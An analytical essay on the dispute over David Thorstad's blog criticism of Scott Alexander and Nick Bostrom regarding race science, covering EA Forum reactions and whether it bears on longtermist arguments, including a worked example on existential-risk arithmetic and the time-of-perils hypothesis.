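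Thorstad told readers that he could not confirm the email was genuine, and he labelled it "alleged". He publicly asked for credible denials and found none. He also wrote to Alexander, who declined to comment. He left out several other documents because he was not satisfied that they were authentic, and he promised to apologise publicly for any view he had wrongly attributed.

The email is probably genuine, but the evidence is not conclusive. Alexander has said that some other troubling comments attributed to him are not his, and he would have had every reason to disown this email too if it were fake. His silence therefore counts for more than silence usually does, since many people refuse on principle to discuss their private letters.

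Alexander's public writing supports part of what the email contains. David Mathers, a Forum user and long-time reader of the blogs, pointed out under Gaensbauer's linkpost that Alexander had reviewed a book by Hanania and had put "moderate probability" on some HBD views. Mathers thought this was not very different from the email. If so, the public writing already shows that Alexander takes HBD seriously, and Thorstad needs the email mainly for the more damaging suggestion that Alexander has hidden his opinion to keep his influence with liberals. Mathers finds that believable, and wonders why else Alexander would have linked to so many HBD writers from his blog. Links are weak evidence of motive, though, so this suggestion depends heavily on an email that Thorstad could not verify.

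Thorstad gave Alexander some credit. He called the "Anti-reactionary FAQ", Alexander's long 2013 rebuttal of neoreaction, one of the most successful criticisms of the movement's excesses. He praised Alexander for drawing attention to sexual harassment of men and by women, and noted that Alexander had written posts in support of social justice. He also briefly quoted Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and included a four-paragraph statement from her so that she could supply the context.

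### How the Forum received Part 4

Gaensbauer's linkpost of November 2024 scored 5, while Thorstad's general update six weeks later scored 98. The update covered all his work, so the difference is weak evidence of what readers thought of his views on race. The scores of individual comments are slightly better evidence.

| Objection | Raised by | Karma | Main response | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
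| Thorstad never argues the science | Kaspar Brandner | 13 | Partial agreement from Gaensbauer | 2 |
| He treats a joke as serious | AnonymousTurtle | 10 | David Mathers | 11 |
| He misdescribes Project Prevention | Nick Laing | 12 | David Mathers | 14 |
| He relies on a leaked email | justsaying | 24 | Jason | 36 |
| | | | Thorstad | 35 |
| Linking to the post spreads the association | justsaying | 1 | None directly | – |

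Brandner wrote that Thorstad "just points at examples" of Alexander stepping outside acceptable opinion and never shows that anything Alexander says is false. This doesn't undermine Thorstad's factual claims, because whether Alexander is sympathetic to HBD doesn't depend on whether HBD is true. It is a stronger objection to Thorstad's condemnation. Mathers listed several reasons why people defend Alexander, including loyalty, in some cases bigotry, and the sincere belief that he had followed the evidence as honestly as he could. Readers who believe this need to hear why the evidence falls short, which Thorstad could have explained in a paragraph without opening a debate about it.

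Matrice Jacobine, who used to take part in rationalist discussions, made the best case for leaving the science alone. Jacobine quoted an old comment by a reader of Alexander's blog, who described arguments about IQ as "entry points" for recruiting people to white nationalism. The recruiter thought that liberals who accept group differences in intelligence can keep believing in universal morality for a while, and that some will then drift towards loyalty to their own race, but conceded that others "stay there and never leave". The comment is good evidence that someone was trying this, but it doesn't show how often it worked.

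The joke was a Tumblr post in which Alexander proposed a cabinet, after a reader asked what he would do if he woke up as Donald Trump on inauguration day. Thorstad reported that it had Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as "welfare czar". AnonymousTurtle pointed out that it also had Bernie Sanders at the Department of Labor and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, at the Treasury. After reading the whole post, Mathers called it "sort of a joke but not really" and conceded that Thorstad could have flagged this. Jacobine thought that Alexander often states real opinions in a humorous tone, and found a later message in which Alexander said he had been "kind of" joking about the foreign policy and then defended it at length.

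AnonymousTurtle was mostly right about this one. The names may well reflect people Alexander likes, but Murray is also a prominent advocate of a basic income, which Alexander has supported, so Alexander could have had an innocent reason to choose him for welfare. The post is weak evidence about race, and Thorstad should have told his readers what kind of post it was. AnonymousTurtle's other example, a shortened quotation from a satirical essay about press coverage of effective altruism, is less convincing because the missing sentence only extends the satire.

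Project Prevention is an American charity that pays drug users to be sterilised or to use long-term birth control, and Alexander has supported it. Laing, who did not endorse the charity, objected that Thorstad had described its wish to work in Haiti as a "slide into open Eugenics". He quoted figures that 61 percent of its 7,833 clients by May 2022 were white and 21 percent were black. On LessWrong, where Gaensbauer had also posted the link, a reader complained that Thorstad attributed "longstanding plans to sterilize people of color" to the founder but then quoted only a remark about offering birth control in Haiti.

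Mathers replied that sterilisation is permanent, unlike the family planning that effective altruists fund. He thought Thorstad was really worried about Alexander's reasons, which he took to be that addicts have bad genes. But he agreed that the founder, who had adopted children of drug users, did not seem to think that way. Laing accepted the point about Alexander and asked why Thorstad had not described the charity accurately and then criticised Alexander. Laing's objection is right, because Thorstad weakened a legitimate worry about Alexander's reasoning by blaming the charity for motives it doesn't seem to have.

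Justsaying called Thorstad's treatment of Alexander "unfair and unethical", said that the case rested almost entirely on the email, and thought the post damaged Thorstad's credibility elsewhere. Jason replied that the email was not new and that Alexander had the time and the platform to put it in context. Thorstad listed his disclaimers and denied that the case rested mainly on the email. He and Jason had the stronger arguments. Justsaying claimed that Alexander had "actively pushed back" against HBD but gave no examples, whereas Thorstad could quote the passage in his post that already acknowledged some examples. The ethical complaint is harder to dismiss, because Brennan published a message whose writer had asked for secrecy, and each new quotation repeats the breach, even if Thorstad did not leak it.

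Justsaying had earlier told Gaensbauer that linking to the post did more to associate effective altruism with HBD than sending a private email could. Justsaying was right about the publicity, which is awkward for Thorstad, who counts debate about race science among its harms. But Gaensbauer, not Thorstad, posted the link, at the request of someone in a private group chat. Justsaying's argument would also rule out nearly all public criticism of private conduct, and Alexander's views were already well known to the people reading the thread.

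The comment with the most karma in that thread, at 30, was Mathers's, about a *New York Times* article on Alexander that many rationalists called a smear in 2021. Mathers thought that people had objected before checking, and that the article had left readers with broadly true impressions, including that Alexander was sympathetic to the view that black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander's defenders would reject that summary, and assigning "moderate probability" to some HBD views is a weaker position than the summary suggests.

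### The series after 2024

By April 2025 Thorstad had reached Part 7 of his series. It is about LessWrong, so it still concerns rationalists, whom he distinguishes from effective altruists. His planned posts about the EA Forum would test his claim about effective altruism much more directly than anything about Manifest.

In the meantime, Thorstad (2026) wrote in *Getting it right (Part 4)* that effective altruists "often do a remarkably good job engaging with their critics", and counted at least 115 Forum posts that discuss his work. He added that many critics feel they have not been treated exactly as they would like. The thread about Alexander is a fair example of both. Readers voted down the post that started it, but participants went on to check the quotations against the originals.

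## Whether the criticism reaches longtermist scholarship

Because Bostrom helped found longtermism, people on both sides have asked whether his 1996 email should change anyone's opinion of longtermist ideas. The answer depends on whether they doubt that an argument is sound, that its author's unsupported judgements deserve trust, or that the community around the author checks its ideas well.

The criticism does not affect whether longtermist arguments are sound. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and neither depends on what its author once wrote to a mailing list or on who spoke at a conference.

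Trust is harder, because longtermist arguments often rest on numbers that nobody can look up. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) quotes Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. They suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Readers who can't reconstruct such a figure have to rely on the judgement of the people who supply it, and can reasonably ask how good that judgement is.

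The email has some bearing on this. At 23, Bostrom drew a conclusion about black people from reading outside his field, and he admitted to liking repugnant formulations. Someone with those habits might also be too quick to accept a shocking estimate about pandemics or AI. But this was one message by a student, and he has since published decades of work in which readers can look for the same fault. Anyone worried about his risk estimates would learn far more from how his forecasts have turned out than from the email.

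Trusting someone to lead is different from trusting their estimates. A contributor to *Some brief, off-the-cuff sociological reflections on the Bostrom email*, a Forum discussion, would not want to entrust a person who made such a statement "with leading an institute directed towards the future of humanity". The contributor was not judging Bostrom as he is now, but the worry makes sense. A director decides whom to hire and which dangers to study, and people with a stake in those decisions need some confidence in the director's goodwill.

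A speaker list is better evidence about a community than about its scholarship, since it shows whom the organisers admire and whom they are willing to lose. A community that loses enough people like the forecaster who stayed away from Manifest will catch fewer of its mistakes. To show that this has happened to longtermism, a critic would need evidence beyond the speaker lists that people left and that errors survived as a result.

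The argument over Alexander is a clearer example. In the thread that Gaensbauer started, Mathers called the rush to dismiss the *New York Times* article "a failure of community epistemics". If he is right, this is evidence that the community reasons poorly, at least when a popular insider is under attack. It doesn't follow that the same people are careless about asteroid risk, where loyalty to a friend hardly matters.

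Some insiders have a much higher opinion of the movement. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* is a post by a blogger who works for the research organisation Forethought. He or she used to wonder how carefully effective altruists had vetted their main ideas, and grew more impressed after getting to know the leaders. This testimony is useful, but meeting impressive people is a poor substitute for checking their claims.

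### What Thorstad's papers argue

Thorstad's academic work is almost entirely about whether arguments are sound, and the abstracts of his papers on longtermism don't draw on his posts about race science. In one paper, he argues against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it depends on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't supported. In another, he argues that, across a range of assumptions, people who think existential risk is very high should place less value on reducing it.

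Thorstad explained the counterintuitive claim about high risk to Into AI Safety by comparing it to illness. Curing someone in their nineties gains less time than curing someone in their thirties, because the older person will probably soon fall ill again. Similarly, if every century is as dangerous as many longtermists think this one is, humanity's future is probably short, so surviving this century gains less. Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by accepting the "time of perils" hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad thinks the arguments for this hypothesis fail.

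Thorstad treats Bostrom as a serious opponent. In the same interview, more than two years after his posts about the email, he said he chose to answer the singularity hypothesis because Bostrom and David Chalmers had both defended it in writing. He called each of them "an excellent philosopher".

Thorstad also tries to keep his own authority out of his papers. He explained in a Forum reply that he doesn't state personal probabilities in them because their arguments would not justify any particular figure, and added that academic readers "don't care a whit for what I think".

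### A worked example

A Forum user, Eevee, brought one of these arguments to the Forum by posting a link to Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023). Thorstad criticizes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at a time for the next billion years. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or just over 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by "a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million people.

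The multiplication is right. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives. Thorstad objects that, to count all those future lives, the 10⁻⁸ must be the amount an action adds to the chance that humanity survives the entire billion years, which is ten million centuries.

If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. Over ten million centuries, even a small r makes survival practically impossible.

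| Constant risk per century | Chance of surviving a billion years |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴⁵ |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³ |
| 1.84 in a million | about 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 37 percent |

For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk has to be about 1.8 in a million per century. Thorstad notes that many effective altruists estimate the current risk at above 10 percent per century. Starting from 10 percent, someone would have to cut the risk by a factor of about 54,000 and keep it there the whole time. (Thorstad gives the required risk as 1.6 in a million and the factor as over 100,000. Both figures are slightly off, but correcting them doesn't undermine his point.) He grants that Bostrom's estimate is not strictly false, but calls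 it "badly misleading" because a cut that sounds tiny is actually enormous.

The objection does not depend on the email. Its inputs are a population, a length of time and a rate of risk, so it would be just as strong if the 2013 paper were anonymous.

Forum readers objected to the assumption that risk is the same in every century. Joe Benton thought there was a substantial probability of a short dangerous period followed by a much longer, safer one, in which case small cuts in present risk would still have enormous expected value. Dan Keys gave an example in which humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a billion. Raising the first chance from 1 percent to just 1.01 percent would then add 10⁻⁸ to the overall chance of lasting a billion years.

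That is a small change, so Bostrom's cut doesn't have to be astronomically large. Thorstad nearly conceded this when he replied that a constant rate is probably a bad average if risk varies a lot between centuries. But he added that people still need reasons to expect a safe period, because "assignments of probability are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument". Readers can look into this disagreement about the future without forming any view of Bostrom's character.

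### Decoupling and community practice

In his papers, Thorstad decouples as strictly as any rationalist could ask, setting an author's character aside to examine the arithmetic. On his blog, he is much more interested in who said something, to whom and with what effect. The two approaches are compatible because an apology or an invitation often has a subtext, which a formula for survival does not. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Decoupling contextualising and rationality* (2022) calls decoupling an essential part of the ethicist's toolkit, but points out that people also communicate through subtext and dog whistles, which nobody can recognise without paying attention to context.

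Thorstad's two lines of criticism come closest in his *Epistemics* series. *Epistemics (Part 10)* defines epistemics as "practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion within a community". Earlier parts deal with peer review, deference, cost-effectiveness analysis and extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence. Part 8 is about two types of decoupling, a subject that matters to the argument over race as well as to philosophy.

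Part 9 is about ironic speech. When Thorstad announced it in 2024, he described authors who use irony to convey politically sensitive messages that they probably endorse, while keeping some plausible deniability. He named nobody, though readers may think of Alexander's joke cabinet.

Thorstad still lists *Epistemics*, *Belonging* and *Human biodiversity* as separate series with separate aims. In his summaries of them, he never offers the Bostrom email as a reason to doubt a longtermist conclusion. Someone could go further and argue that a community that protects its friends from criticism about race probably also protects its favourite claims about extinction. That suspicion is reasonable, but the way to test it is to examine how people review claims about extinction. Thorstad's posts on peer review are more useful for that than anything about Manifest.

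### Torres and "dysgenic pressures"

Émile Torres, who found the email, does use it as evidence of what longtermism is. Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids". Torres's argument doesn't rest on the email alone. Torres wrote that a single statement shouldn't define anyone's career, and presented the email as background to everything Bostrom has written since.

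The main evidence is Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, one of longtermism's founding documents, which lists "dysgenic pressures" among them. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated "in some places". He thought that if this went on for long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres points out that such worries motivated forced sterilisation and immigration restrictions in the twentieth century. Torres also sees a racial link, because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups when Bostrom was writing.

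Torres also cites a 2017 book chapter in which Bostrom and Anders Sandberg repeated the claim that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. They relied on three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and nonwhite people. The criticism of their sources is fair, and the chapter shows that the concern was not a single lapse.

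The racial reading of the 2002 passage is still an inference, since the lines Torres quotes don't mention race. Bostrom also played down the danger in that paper, noting that IQ scores had been rising. He thought natural selection was too slow to have much effect before other developments made the issue moot. Elsewhere he called racism unacceptable, and a transhumanist FAQ that he mostly wrote rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind the old eugenics programmes. Torres quotes both statements but thinks the rest of the evidence outweighs them.

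Even if Torres is right about Bostrom, longtermism's central argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's views on heredity. Its premises are that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them and that present actions can affect how their lives go. None of these is about intelligence or race. Removing "dysgenic pressures" from Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks would leave the case for tracking asteroids just as strong.

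Torres has a better case about the values in the theory. The definition of existential risk refers to humanity's "potential", which somebody has to define. A thinker who values intelligence above most other things may count a less intelligent but contented humanity as a disaster, and readers who don't share that preference should notice when it enters the argument. But they can object to that preference directly, wherever it came from.

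Torres says that not every longtermist holds the views in question, and that the complaint is about what influential longtermists have expressed, promoted or tolerated. That complaint can be assessed person by person, but it is too narrow to support a verdict on longtermism as a theory. Torres also predicts that putting longtermism into practice would entrench white supremacy, which would need separate evidence.

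Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he is usually sceptical of "one shot objections", or arguments that longtermism has a single fatal flaw. His planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, instead combines many smaller challenges that he hopes people with ordinary moral views can accept.

### Thorstad's own credibility

Thorstad's critics have reasoned the same way about him. When justsaying complained under Thorstad's 2024 update that the post about Alexander undermined Thorstad's credibility elsewhere, Mathers replied that this seemed "worryingly like epistemic closure", meaning a refusal to listen to outsiders. Mathers argued that much of Thorstad's work is philosophical criticism that isn't especially technical, so people can "just assess that" for themselves unless Thorstad was outright lying. Mathers treats Alexander the same way. He distrusts Alexander's political judgement because of human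 biodiversity, but still values his writing on antidepressants and the replication crisis.

Mathers is right about the mathematics, because readers can check it without first deciding whether Thorstad was fair to Alexander. Anyone with a calculator can find the slips in the worked example and see that the argument survives them. Another reader, Zachary Brown, caught a mistake in the same post's explanation of absolute risk, and Thorstad acknowledged it within half an hour.

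Thorstad's reputation matters more where readers depend on his summaries. If he described Project Prevention inaccurately, someone relying on his account of a long report about engineered viruses has a reason to check the report itself. On another occasion, Mathers called Thorstad's work on existential risk "very serious" and found it disturbing that leading organisations seemed to have ignored it, but also thought Thorstad tends to push points in his favour a bit far. Discounting his claims to that extent seems sensible, and is much less than justsaying had in mind.

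Many of his opponents ignore the race posts. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejected his conclusions but called his objections "consistently thoughtful and interesting", and never mentioned race. The blogger mainly argued that people should give some credence to a future in which the risk of extinction is close to zero. If there is a 10 percent chance that such a state is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity would reach it after escaping one catastrophe, then reducing existential risk is about 100 times less valuable than if safety were guaranteed. That reduction hardly matters if the future might contain 10⁵² people, the larger of Bostrom's estimates.

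Thorstad answered on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, where he called this move "the nontrivial probability gambit". He objected that his opponents assign a convenient probability to a strong claim without new evidence for it. He invented a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols, and said he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but the versions behind the largest estimates combine the bold claims that risk is very high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years.

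He also argued that longtermists can't keep making this move, because each use reduces the value of their projects by orders of magnitude. How much this weakens their case depends on the initial estimate of future lives. Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ would stay large after only a few such discounts, while 10⁵² would stay large after a great many, so much of the dispute is about whether anyone should take the larger figure seriously.

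The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had also criticised, replied that carols are not remotely as credible as a time of perils. He said he had only been explaining how expected value works, and accused Thorstad of "poor reading comprehension". Another commenter suggested that their actual disagreement was about whether the time of perils deserves a very low probability. If "very low" meant less than about 1 in 10,000, the commenter would side with Chappell.
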